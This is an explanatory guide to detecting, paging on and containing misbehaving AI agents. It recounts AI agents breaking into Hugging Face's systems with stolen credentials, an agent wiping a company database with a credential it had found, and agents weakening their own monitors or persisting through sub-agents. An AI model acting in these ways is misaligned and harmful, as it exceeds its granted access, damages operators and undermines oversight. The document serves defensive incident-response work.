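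An operator can give each incident two grades, one for urgency and one for the harm already done. Urgency depends on whether the agent may still be acting, what its credentials allow, and whether anyone could undo its next action. The harm grade determines who needs to be told and how much repair is needed. If an agent with administrator rights has harmed no one so far, the operator would page responders immediately but would not yet have many people to notify.

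When setting severity, responders should count the privileges an agent holds as well as those it has used. The OpenAI agents that took over the package service in June could reach other machines long before they reached Hugging Face. Owiredu-Ashley notes that whether an action can be reversed depends as much on the environment as on the action. Overwriting part of a file is a small nuisance if the drive keeps version history, but permanent if it doesn't. An operator therefore has to check each of its own tools rather than copy another company's list of irreversible actions.

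Spread includes how far a fault could reach as well as how many customers it has affected so far. A fault in the operator's instructions will probably stay within that company, but a fault in the model could affect other companies, so it is a reason to alert the provider even when the operator's loss is small.

### Why doubtful cases get the higher grade

Responders rarely know the answers to these questions when they set the severity. Microsoft's training unit tells them to pick the higher level when in doubt, because downgrading a P1 to a P2 is safer than treating a real P1 as a P3.

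Suppose a false page costs the invoice company $300 in lost sleep and an hour of work, and missing a real incident overnight would cost it a $48,000 payment. Paging someone is then worth it whenever the chance that the incident is real exceeds $300 divided by $48,000, or about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but in most serious cases the costs are so unequal that paging on a small chance would still be worth it if the figures changed a lot.

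This calculation treats each alert on its own. Suppose the company's agents complete 1,000 harmless runs and one harmful run a day, and an automatic grader flags the harmful run along with 2% of the harmless ones. The on-call engineer gets 21 pages a day, of which one is real, and at 15 minutes each they take more than five hours. After a week of this, the engineer will probably start acknowledging pages without reading them closely, including the real one. The $300 cost of a false page leaves out this slower response to real incidents.

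The language models in the AgentDojo experiment tended to grade severity too high, usually because they misclassified a harmless message to an outsider as an attack. Owiredu-Ashley argues that a safety tool should err in that direction, which is right for a single decision. But half of the 188 graded runs were harmful by design. In a company where nearly every run is harmless, the same tendency would produce mostly false alarms.

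Raising the threshold for a page makes it easier to miss an attack whose early signs look unimportant on their own. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the first signs of the Hugging Face attack as low-confidence probes, each too minor to trigger escalation. Hugging Face says it found the intrusion when its detection system, which uses a language model to separate security signals from noise, connected several of these signals, apparently on the third day the agents were inside.

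This suggests grading groups of alerts as well as single ones. Five failed logins by an agent might each deserve a ticket, but if they are followed by a successful login on a machine outside its task, the group should trigger a page. Decoys also help. SANS recommends fake credentials and fake package registries. The invoice agent has no legitimate reason to use a bank token the company planted as bait, so an alert from that token can trigger a page immediately with little risk of a false alarm.

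A company can also keep the higher grade easy to assign by making it temporary. The responder who takes the page should be able to lower the grade within minutes without defending the decision to a committee. If lowering a grade is awkward, staff will learn to avoid high grades.

### From alert to incident lead

An alert is a message from a monitoring tool and may go unread. A page is an urgent alert to a named person on call, who must acknowledge it. Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday the invoice agent adds a new supplier and requests five payments to it within a minute.

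The monitoring tool raises an alert, and a rule assigns it the highest severity. Paging software then phones the engineer on call. If she acknowledges the page, the software stops calling and records that she is in charge. If she doesn't respond before the acknowledgement window closes, the software pages someone else.

GitLab, which makes software development tools, has published how it divides incident response into two tiers. Tier 1 responders take alerts from every system and work out what is broken and how serious it is. They can page Tier 2, the specialists in a particular system, who must respond to a critical page within 15 minutes. If the specialists need help, they escalate to management. GitLab says one purpose of the tiers is to avoid paging everyone for every issue. The 15-minute limit is only one company's practice, but it is a useful reference point.

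If each person has 15 minutes to answer a page, two people who miss theirs delay the response by half an hour, and a third can add another 15 minutes. The company therefore needs a time limit for the whole chain as well as for each person. Adventure Works pages all its on-call engineers at once for a P1 and expects an incident commander within five minutes. Paging everyone at once is faster, but it wakes several people for each false alarm, so it suits only the top grade.

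A responder can also acknowledge a page without acting on the incident. Adventure Works gives its incident commander a card for the first five minutes. The commander acknowledges the page, checks the grade, opens a chat thread, appoints a technical lead and someone to handle communications, and asks for a first assessment. None of these steps stops anything, which is fine for an outage because the service is already down and the task is to restore it. If an agent is still sending payments, the first step on the card needs to be pausing the agent or checking that software has already paused it.

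It makes sense to split incident response into separate roles. The incident commander coordinates and makes decisions but does not investigate the fault. The technical lead investigates and reports every 15 to 30 minutes, while the communications lead keeps customers and executives informed. In a small company, one person may hold all three roles at 02:00 but should know to hand two of them over when colleagues arrive.

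The person who answers the page needs the authority to stop the agent. In Adventure Works' sample report on a fictional incident, monitoring detected the fault within two minutes and an engineer diagnosed it in 18. But the commander didn't know who could approve going back to an earlier version of the model, which the report lists as a problem. An operator can remove that doubt by putting in writing that the on-call engineer may pause any agent at any hour, without asking permission and without being blamed if the alarm is false.

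In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach proposes that laboratories stop a run when it crosses a trust boundary, even if the behaviour looks scientifically interesting. This rule would leave less of the decision to judgement. A laboratory running a hacking test has a reason to keep watching, so it should set the rule before the test starts.

### The page to the provider

Microsoft's agent template tells the operator to notify regulators, customers and its own staff. It doesn't mention the company that supplies the model. Adventure Works provides for emergency help from vendors, but its commander's card says to contact a vendor immediately "if vendor issue confirmed". With a language model, waiting for confirmation may mean contacting the vendor too late. An operator using a model through an API can see that its agent made a strange decision, but often can't tell whether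 the cause is the model, a planted instruction or the operator's own prompt. The provider may be the only one able to confirm a fault in the model, so the operator should contact the provider when it reasonably suspects one.

At the fictional company, second-level staff handle contact with vendors, but they hear about a P1 only when the first level escalates it or it has lasted an hour. Directors, who control emergency support contracts, join after two hours. An operator that copied this structure could meet its five-minute target internally and still leave the provider uninformed for an hour or more.

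The call should go to a number or channel that a person answers at any hour and that can reach someone able to restrict the model or the account. The public inbox that received the Medicare notice would not qualify. Providers need the same kind of contact for outsiders. Hugging Face did not know whose model was inside its systems, so it could not have called the right company. Dubach recommends that whoever is in charge of an incident have a tested way to reach affected third parties.

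A useful first message from the invoice company would contain the account and model version, the identifiers and times of the suspicious requests, what the agent did, and whether it may still be acting. It should also request a specific action that the provider can take within a minute, such as "suspend this API key now, and we accept that our customer-service assistant will stop too". A request to "please investigate" could just produce a ticket. The provider has to verify the caller before acting, since otherwise anyone could shut down a competitor's agents with a phone call. Agreeing on a code or a list of authorised callers in advance saves time during an incident.

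Contacting another company involved in an incident can also supply a missing fact. According to Willison, OpenAI realised that it and Hugging Face were dealing with the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the stolen credentials.

Support contracts often promise a first response within a set number of minutes or hours. This normally means a reply, perhaps from someone who can only open a ticket, and the model may keep serving the agent in the meantime. GitLab's 15-minute limit also covers only the response, not the resolution. For a P2, Adventure Works gives engineers 30 minutes to diagnose the problem and four hours to schedule a fix, but that rule sets no deadline for completing the fix.

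An operator comparing support plans should therefore check whether the promised response time applies at weekends, whether an automatic reply satisfies it, and who decides that an incident qualifies for the fastest tier. Most importantly, it should check whether the contract sets any deadline for restricting the model or the account. If there is no such deadline, the operator should plan as if it will have to stop the agent without the provider's help.

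### What a quarter of an hour allows

Hugging Face's logs let us estimate how much an agent does while a page goes unanswered. The interactive replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* shows 17,613 recovered actions. noze's daily figures add up to the same total: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The first and last actions were 107 hours and 46 minutes apart, which SC Media's *Dead drops in public* rounds to 108 hours.

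The agents averaged about 2.7 actions a minute over the whole period. On 11 July, when they entered Hugging Face's production systems, they took 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute. Multiplying the rate by the delay before a person takes charge gives the number of actions an agent would take in that time.

| Delay | At the rate of 10 July | At the average rate | At the rate of 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
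| 5 minutes | 4 | 14 | 27 |
| 15 minutes | 12 | 41 | 80 |
| 1 hour | 47 | 163 | 320 |
| 4 hours | 189 | 654 | 1,280 |

At the pace of 11 July, one missed page with a 15-minute window therefore allows about 80 more actions. The four-hour window that Microsoft's template sets for a successful prompt injection would allow almost 1,300.

These numbers look more alarming than they should. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). The total also includes work on an outside machine that the agents used as a launchpad, according to the company's summary in Schneier. Many agents were working at once, and a single invoice agent would normally do far less. But the logs contain only the actions that investigators could recover, and a daily average hides short bursts.

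The number of actions is also a poor measure of damage. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents got into one secret object, which held 136 keys. A responder who counted successes and failures would have concluded that the controls were mostly working.

How quickly the agents gained more access is a better guide to how fast a response needs to be. According to noze, they gained full control of one of Hugging Face's machines at 19:53 on 11 July and connected it to the company's private network at 21:23. At 22:43, two hours and 50 minutes after taking control of the machine, they used a stolen credential to get administrator rights over several clusters, groups of machines that run the company's services.

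If an alert at 19:53 had led to a page, a responder who stopped the agents within 15 minutes would have acted by 20:08, more than an hour before they joined the private network. Stopping them within an hour would also have prevented that step. A four-hour deadline would have expired at 23:53, after the agents had administrator rights over the clusters. At that stage of this intrusion, shortening the deadline from four hours to one would have mattered much more than shortening it from 15 minutes to five.

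However, OpenAI's table dates the first leak of production data to 04:38 that morning, over 15 hours before the agents took control of the machine. Paging someone at 19:53 could have kept the intrusion from spreading, but it couldn't have recovered the data that had already leaked.

### When no response is fast enough

Some harms are complete as soon as the agent acts. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) try to identify when this makes detection useless as a safeguard. They work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper, dated 22 August, is preliminary and gives only their own views.

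They start from the way banks estimate losses on loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, the equivalent is:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity if it happens × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the agent can reach. Suppose the invoice agent can reach an account holding $2 million, makes a harmful payment in one run out of 1,000, and loses 5% of the account when it does. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $100 a run. A faster response could reduce the 5% by stopping the agent sooner, and giving the agent a smaller account would reduce the $2 million.

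An average loss of $100 can include a small chance of losing everything, so Nagaraj and Lee also consider limits on losses in the worst cases. They argue that when an action causes irreversible harm that review cannot intercept, no combination of controls that act after the event can satisfy such a limit, and only prevention can. In a later chapter, they similarly find that the chance of an irreversible disaster is the same under every policy for monitoring the agents and intervening while they run. It changes only if someone reduces the rate at which such disasters arise.

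The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, since better review won't help if review can't intercept the action. The paper presents all its numerical values as illustrative. It is still useful because it makes the assumption explicit, so an operator can check whether it holds for each of the agent's tools.

A simple way to do this is to compare times. (The following inequality is a simplification and does not come from Nagaraj and Lee.) Responding to a harmful action can prevent its harm only if

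d + a + s < h

where d is the time from the action to an alert, a is the time from the alert until a person takes charge, s is the time that person needs to cancel the action, and h is the time from the action until nobody can undo it. All four are in the same unit, such as minutes.

If the bank holds a payment for four hours before sending it, h is 240 minutes. If the alert comes after 10 minutes, the paging chain takes 45 and cancelling the payment takes 20, the total is 75 minutes, so the company can stop the payment in time. With an instant transfer, h is zero, so the company can't, however fast its staff respond. Stopping the agent would prevent the next transfer but wouldn't reverse this one.

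The estimate for d needs to be realistic. In the earlier duplicate-payment example, the clerk noticed after 53 hours, so even a two-day hold would have been too short. Organisations tend to set targets for a because they control the on-call schedule, but in most of the 2026 cases d was far longer than a.

When the inequality fails, an operator can sometimes change h. It can switch on version history for files, or ask the bank to delay payments to new suppliers. It can also require a person to approve a transfer before the bank sends it, in which case Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review doesn't intercept the action no longer holds. Approval slows the agent down and people may approve requests carelessly, so it makes most sense for a few actions with large and permanent consequences. If the agent doesn't need to take an action, removing the ability is better. Nagaraj and Lee argue that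 deleting a dangerous ability protects against more capable attackers in the future, whereas a control that only makes it harder to use must be continually strengthened.

When many agents share one model, a fault in the model can affect them all at once, so running more agents on it doesn't spread the risk the way lending to more borrowers might. An operator with a backup agent should check whether it uses the same model, because a backup with the same fault may make the same payment.

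Spending limits are also a form of prevention, but a limit on each payment can fail when an agent acts quickly. At the pace of 11 July, an agent allowed to send up to $1,000 at a time could send $80,000 in 15 minutes if every payment went through. A daily limit of $5,000, enforced by the bank, would cap the day's loss even if nobody answered the page until morning.

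## How does an operator contain a running agent?

An operator has roughly nine ways to limit a running agent, from requiring a person's approval for each payment to stopping every agent with the same configuration. The table lists them from mildest to most drastic, but a responder should not use them in that order. The times are estimates based on how agents work, not on any standard, and they assume the operator built each control in advance.

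| Step | What it cuts off | What keeps running | Time to take effect | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require human approval | Listed actions that nobody has approved | Reading, planning and unlisted actions | Next tool call | Speed; requests pile up |
| Disable one tool | Actions through that tool | Other tools, including any that reach the same system | Next tool call | Tasks that need the tool |
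| Make access read-only | Changes to connected systems | Reading, and leaks that reading allows | Next call, if the service checks permissions each time | Half-finished updates |
| Pause the session | New decisions and tool calls | Calls already sent, credentials, sub-agents, queued jobs | Seconds | Deadlines; connections that time out |
| Kill the session | The session, permanently | The same things as a pause | Seconds | Unsaved state; half-finished transactions |
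| Revoke credentials | Access to services that honour the revocation | Work on the agent's own machine; services that haven't heard | Seconds, or until the token expires | Anything else that uses the same credential |
| Block outbound traffic | New connections to the outside | Work on the machine; jobs already at outside services | Seconds, but open connections may survive | Delivery of logs |
| Isolate the host | All network traffic to and from the machine | Programs on the machine; copies elsewhere; outside jobs | Seconds to minutes | Every other program on the machine that uses the network |
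| Stop all agents with the same configuration | The same fault in other agents | Those agents' credentials and queued jobs | Minutes, if an inventory exists | The whole business process |

If the provider hosts the agent, the operator usually can't block the machine's traffic or isolate it.

### Limiting an agent that keeps working

An approval step holds an agent's request in the harness until a person accepts it. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha (2026) proposes requiring approval for payments, external emails, destructive operations and privilege changes. The reviewer needs to see the details of each request, because a $48,000 payment to Northgate Supplies may look routine to someone who can't see that the bank account number changed the day before.

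Disabling a tool is more reliable, provided the operator does it in the right place. Adding "do not use the payment tool" to the agent's instructions doesn't disable the tool, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. The operator can have the harness refuse payment requests, but this works only if every payment goes through the harness. An agent that can also run code and find the bank token can contact the bank directly. The safest method is therefore to remove the agent's permission to pay at the bank itself, so that the bank refuses the request.

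In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes an incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent trying to fix what looked like a configuration problem found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. Disabling the agent's official database tool might not have prevented this, because the agent had found another way to access the database.

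Operators also need to be able to remove one tool without rebuilding the whole agent. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) says that being able to revoke one connector in minutes makes the difference between containing only the affected part and causing a service outage. The invoice company therefore needs a switch that turns off the bank connection, and the on-call engineer needs to have used that switch before.

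Read-only access stops the agent from changing a supplier's details, but the agent can still read them and may be able to leak data. For example, an agent that can open web pages can put confidential text into the address it requests. Read-only access is therefore a good choice for preventing bad edits but a poor one for preventing leaks.

A pause stops the harness from calling the model for the next action, but keeps the conversation and working files. It doesn't stop requests the agent has already sent, so a payment request sent one second before the pause will still reach the bank.

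### What survives a session kill

Killing the session ends the loop for good, but several things can outlast it.

Sub-agents may run as separate programs. If an invoice agent started forty of them, killing the parent may leave forty payment loops running unless the harness records which sessions the parent started and ends those too. Queued jobs, such as a payment scheduled for Friday, also remain in the queue.

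Many hosting platforms treat a stopped program as a failure and automatically launch a replacement, so before killing an agent, the operator has to tell the platform not to restart it. The agent may also have created its own way to restart or regain access, which security staff call a persistence mechanism. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the examples of malicious code that relaunches and code planted to reopen access later. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to map such mechanisms in advance and, where possible, to use single-use infrastructure, meaning machines discarded after one task.

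Killing an agent can also leave a transaction half finished. Suppose the invoice agent schedules a $48,000 payment and then marks the invoice as paid in the accounting system. If the responder kills it between the two actions, the bank has the payment but the accounts still show the invoice as unpaid, so the next agent to process the invoice will pay it again. If the agent marks the invoice first, a kill at the same point leaves the supplier unpaid.

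The operator can reduce this risk by giving each payment a unique reference and having the bank reject any repeat. After a kill, someone should still compare the agent's last actions with the bank's records and complete or reverse whatever is unfinished. No other agent should process the same invoices until that person has finished.

### How long a token outlives the agent

Killing a session usually leaves its credentials valid. NHIMG, which offers training on the identities that software uses, says containment should include both pausing an agent and removing its access, because pausing alone leaves its permissions active.

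To use a connected service, an agent often presents an access token, which an identity system issues and the service accepts as proof of permission. Access tokens commonly expire after about an hour. The harness may also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer, often days or weeks, and lets the harness get new access tokens without anyone logging in again. Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires.

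How quickly revoking a token takes effect depends on how each service checks tokens. Some services check with the identity system on every request, so a revoked token fails on the next call. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, which is faster and works even when the identity system is down, but they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The revocation standard for OAuth, the most common system of this kind, requires identity systems that follow it to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

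Suppose the invoice agent received a one-hour access token at 13:50, and a responder kills the session and revokes the refresh token at 14:05. Nobody can then use the refresh token to get another access token, but if the bank checks only signatures, it will accept the existing access token until 14:50. A sub-agent with a copy can still use it, just as OpenAI's agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion on 11 July, those 45 minutes would allow about 240 actions.

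The time for which a service remains exposed after a revocation is

exposure = the smaller of L and P

where L is the token's remaining life and P is the time until the service learns of the revocation. If the service never learns of it, the exposure is L.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, is designed to shorten P. A service subscribes to messages from the identity system. When the operator ends the agent's session there, the identity system sends each subscribed service a signed notice that the session has been revoked, including whose session it was. The service checks the signature, finds the matching session and can then end it. If the bank acts on the message within 30 seconds, its exposure falls from 45 minutes to half a minute.

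CAEP helps only with services that have subscribed, and it standardises the message but not the service's response. Messages can also arrive late, because a service may collect them at intervals. The operator should therefore check whether each important service supports CAEP and test how long it takes to refuse a revoked agent.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce L, which helps with every service that checks expiry. With five-minute tokens, the bank's exposure could never exceed five minutes. But the harness would need twelve times as many new tokens as with one-hour tokens, and an outage of the identity system would halt every agent within five minutes. I expect most operators would accept these drawbacks for an agent that can move money.

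The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, told NIST that agent frameworks commonly acquire broad credentials that last indefinitely and aren't automatically revoked when the agent misbehaves. For a permanent API key, L has no limit, so the operator has to delete the key at the service that issued it.

Revoking an agent's access also locks out anyone who shares its credentials. If the invoice agent uses the finance director's account, for example, the director loses access too, and may be the person trying to cancel the payments. Specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. An operator can then cut off one agent without first working out who else would lose access.

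Participants in NIST's May workshop said credential revocation and "authorization-scoped containment" need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov. Authorization-scoped containment sets the boundary around everything an agent has permission to reach instead of around the machine it runs on. Isolating the machine may not be enough, because an agent's token works from any machine that holds it.

### Stopping harm without destroying evidence

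Responders can't recreate a lost record by rerunning the agent. Meghnagi and colleagues note that investigators have to reconstruct events from logs because the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. They recommend keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of company documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction.

Containment can destroy some of this evidence. Killing the agent may erase whatever the session held only in memory, and deleting a temporary machine also deletes its files. Blocking all outbound traffic can stop logs from reaching the server that stores them. A careful responder would therefore work in roughly the following order, which draws on Dehghantanha's advice but fills in the sequence.

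1. Remove the permission that could cause permanent harm, such as the right to make payments.
2. Pause the session and its sub-agents, and freeze their queued jobs without deleting them.
3. Note which credentials the agent holds, then revoke them, starting with the most powerful.
4. Block outbound traffic, except for the channel that carries logs to separate storage.
5. Copy the conversation, memory, working files and queue to a place the agent can't reach.
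6. Kill the session, with automatic restart switched off.
7. Cancel or reverse unfinished transactions and record each change.

The first four steps should take minutes at most, and scripts can automate much of the work. Dehghantanha advises making clean-up steps safe to repeat. An engineer responding in the middle of the night may not be sure whether the first attempt worked and may need to run them again.

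Storing logs off the agent's machine is important because the agent may be able to change records kept there. A Mitiga executive says in TechRadar that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past, and recommends treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim.

Sometimes the operator should give up evidence to stop harm sooner. If an agent is sending payments every few seconds and the only working control is the kill button, the responder should press it and lose the session's memory rather than let the agent send another $48,000. The need to preserve evidence is a reason to build narrower controls before an incident.

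### Experiments with agents that clean up after themselves

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested whether agents can contain and repair incidents without waiting for a person. AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, works inside the agent's own loop. Each of its rules consists of a tool that triggers a check, a description of the incident in ordinary language, and instructions for responding to it.

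In one example, a person asks an agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Because the agent has just run code, AIR has the model check whether a sensitive file is now exposed. The model finds the exposed copy, deletes it, looks for other exposed files and ends the task. It then writes a second rule that blocks similar plans in future.

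The researchers ran AIR on three kinds of agent, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that wrote and ran code, one that did household tasks in a simulated home, and one that used a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks, counted only those in which an incident occurred, and judged the results by hand. The table totals their results by category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | New rule prevented a repeat | Time to detect and repair |
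|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 counted as repairable | 535 (94%) | 17 seconds |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 31 seconds |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) | 38 seconds |

These are good results, and 38 seconds is far quicker than any paging chain. But the repair figure for the code agent covers only seven of its 25 incident categories. Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable in the other 18, which contain 445 of the 567 incidents, because they considered the effects irreversible. That is fair for deleting files or posting secrets online, but odd for at least ten of the 18, which are kinds of faulty code that someone could presumably correct, such as a duplicate key in a list. The experiment shows that some harm can't be undone but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

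The code agent's detection figures are also inconsistent. AIR is supposed to write a rule against repeats only after detecting an incident, but for missing default cases, a type of programming error, the paper reports that it detected 19 of 30 incidents and wrote 25 successful rules. The paper attributes the low detection count to the agent often failing to produce the error, but tasks without an incident shouldn't have been counted among the 30.

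Writing the clean-up steps before an incident evidently helps. When the researchers removed the repair instructions and left the agent to work out its own response, the household agent's success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. (These percentages come from a separate comparison, so they differ slightly from the table.) The new rules also reduced repeat incidents. Among 100 sampled code tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third.

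AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the agent completed only eight of the browser tasks. Zero false alarms in 85 tasks is still statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have about 35 wrongly interrupted. The checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

I would be wary of using AIR alone for the invoice agent. It relies on the model that made the mistake to recognise and repair it, and a fraudster who has manipulated the agent may be able to manipulate the check too. Some of its repairs also destroy evidence. For example, its sample rule for a phishing email deletes the message from the inbox. And it checks for an incident only after each action, when a single command could already have wiped a database. The operator can preserve evidence by having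 the agent move suspicious material to a protected folder, but the other two problems need controls outside the agent.

### When a sudden stop does damage

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, worry about the opposite mistake, which is stopping an agent too abruptly. MI9 is a proposed system for supervising agents, developed at the bank Barclays, though the paper gives only its authors' views. It has four levels of containment:

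- **Monitoring:** the agent continues, with more logging and human checks on risky decisions.
- **Planning intervention:** the agent finishes its current task but can't start new plans or change its goals until someone reviews it.
- **Tool restriction:** the agent loses certain tools or gets read-only versions.
- **Execution isolation:** the agent moves to a closed environment where its tools return realistic but fake results.

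MI9 terminates an agent only for critical violations that the other levels of response can't contain. If it restricts a parent agent, it can also revoke the sub-agents' permissions so that the parent can't pass the forbidden work to them.

The argument for this caution is that stopping an agent midway can corrupt its state, leave important work incomplete, or end its supervision of other agents. Wang and colleagues' main example is a bank's trading agent that buys an investment and then makes a second trade to offset the risk. If someone stops the agent between the two trades, the bank is exposed to a fall in the investment's price.

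This is a good reason to plan how each agent should stop, but a weaker argument for milder containment. Taking away the trading tool at the same moment, or moving the agent to an environment with fake trades, would leave the bank just as exposed. In the fake environment, the agent's records would also show a protective trade that never happened. The bank needs a person or a simple separate program that can complete the second trade. For the invoice agent, the clerk who checks the last payment against the accounts fills this role.

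Letting an agent finish its current task is risky when that task is causing the harm. If the invoice agent has started sending $48,000 to a fraudster, planning intervention would let the payment go through.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 fictional scenarios and logs, using language models to write them and to score the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but stopped only about 58% of attempted violations before they were completed. The researchers did not measure the damage from killing an agent, so the paper contains no evidence about how often a sudden stop does more harm than a gradual one.

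ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish article on the security company Check Point, proposes choosing the response based on why the agent is misbehaving. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, software should stop the agent immediately. If the agent is pursuing its task too eagerly, which Check Point says is much more common, software should block the dangerous action and offer a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, offering alternatives prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their work almost as often as with no safeguards.

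In the first few minutes, a responder usually doesn't know the cause of an incident, but can more easily establish what the agent's next action could do. If that action could cause permanent harm, the operator should immediately remove the agent's ability to take it, killing the session if there is no narrower way. The operator should accept an inconvenience such as a half-written report to prevent the loss of a database. If someone could easily reverse the action, the operator has time to pause the agent and review what it is doing.

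### Which steps can run without a person

Some containment steps have to run automatically because nobody can answer a page in nine seconds. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and software to enforce it.

Software can safely take a containment step without waiting for a person when the step affects only one agent and the operator can easily undo it. Such steps include requiring approval for the agent's actions, disabling a tool, switching the agent to read-only access, pausing a session, and revoking tokens that only that agent uses, since new ones are easy to issue. A false alarm then delays some invoices until an engineer looks at them. If nobody answers the page, the agent should stay paused, because a pause that expires would release the agent while no one is watching.

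A person should usually decide whether to isolate a shared machine, cancel a credential that other systems need, or reverse a payment, because these steps can harm customers and colleagues unconnected to the incident. A person should also usually decide whether to stop all agents with the same configuration, but software could pause them if several break the same rule within a few minutes, since that suggests a shared fault.

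The exception is an agent that can do permanent damage faster than anyone can respond. If an agent can write to a production database, for example, the operator should let software cut that access at the first serious warning and accept some false alarms. Check Point warns that users may look for ways around the automatic stop if it interrupts ordinary work too often. In that case, the operator should narrow the trigger, for example so that it responds to an attempt to delete a backup but not to every unusual query.

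An operator also has to decide what happens when monitoring fails. The agencies' practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Pausing the invoice agent whenever its monitor goes down would let an ordinary software crash delay payments, but if the agent kept running, one able to disable its monitor could also escape every automatic stop that depends on the monitor. A late payment is usually easy to fix, so the invoice company should pause the agent.

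## How can responders tell that an agent has stopped?

A responder sends the invoice agent a kill command at 10:00 and gets no reply. The agent may have stopped before it could answer, or it may be running slowly. The network may have lost the command or delayed the reply. It is also possible that the operator's connection to the agent's machine has failed while that machine's connection to the bank still works. In that case, the agent can keep paying suppliers even though the operator has lost contact with it.

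An agent that doesn't answer its controllers is unreachable, but it may still be acting. To confirm that it has stopped, responders need positive evidence that the agent, its copies and anything it left running can no longer act.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to keep databases consistent when machines fail. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no method can guarantee that a group of programs will agree on a single value, 0 or 1, if one of them may stop without warning and there is no limit on how long a program may take to act or a message to arrive. A bank's computers need this kind of agreement when they decide whether to record a transaction.

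The theorem is about agreement, and it assumes rather than proves that a dead program looks the same as a slow one. The programs in the paper have no shared clocks and no way to detect a death, and a message can take any length of time.

The proof compares two starting situations that differ only in the value one program holds, where the group would settle on 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If that program stays silent, the others receive the same messages in both situations, so they must be able to reach the same answer in both. The outcome of at least one situation was therefore still open. The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order of messages can keep the group undecided forever.

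The network in the paper delivers every message exactly once, so responders would have trouble telling a stopped agent from a slow one even if no message were ever lost. A responder who sends the kill command ten times and gets no answer has learned little more than from the first attempt, because the agent might still be slow. Fischer and colleagues add that such problems can have practical solutions under realistic assumptions about timing. To confirm a stop, a responder therefore needs timing assumptions that are safe to rely on.

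### What a timeout establishes

A timeout is a limit on how long to wait for a message before treating the sender as failed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a common way to use one. Each program regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If another program hears nothing within its time limit, it adds the silent program to a list of suspects. If a message from the suspect arrives later, the waiting program removes the suspect from the list and lengthens the limit to make the same mistake less likely.

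Suppose the invoice agent's harness sends such a message every 10 seconds and the network normally delivers it within 5. After 15 seconds of silence, the operator has good reason to page someone. But the network may be unusually slow, or the part of the harness that sends the messages may have crashed while the payment loop keeps running.

Chandra and Toueg prove that if delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one, then from some point on their method suspects every program that has crashed and no program that is running. Nobody can tell when that point has arrived, so any particular suspicion may be wrong, which is why Chandra and Toueg treat suspicions as hints. A reply does prove that the program had not crashed before sending it.

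The method also assumes that a crashed program stays crashed, which isn't true of an agent that its hosting platform restarts.

Chandra and Toueg compare their approach with a different one used by Isis, a toolkit for building fault-tolerant software. When a program didn't respond before a timeout, Isis treated it as crashed and removed it from every group it belonged to. This could exclude a healthy program that was still running, so Isis used a timeout of more than ten seconds to make such mistakes less likely.

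Isis is the better model for incident response. An operator may never find out whether a silent agent is still running, but it can prevent the agent from doing anything important. Leases and fencing are the two standard ways to do this.

### Permission that expires

A lease is permission that expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A workstation might get a ten-second lease on a file, during which the server would not change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation didn't answer a request for approval, the server waited for the lease to expire and then made the change, without having to find out whether the workstation had crashed.

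Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later Andrew file system, whose permissions effectively had no end date. If an Andrew server lost contact with a workstation, it still let other people change files the workstation had copied. The workstation could keep using its outdated copies for up to ten minutes, until it next contacted the server.

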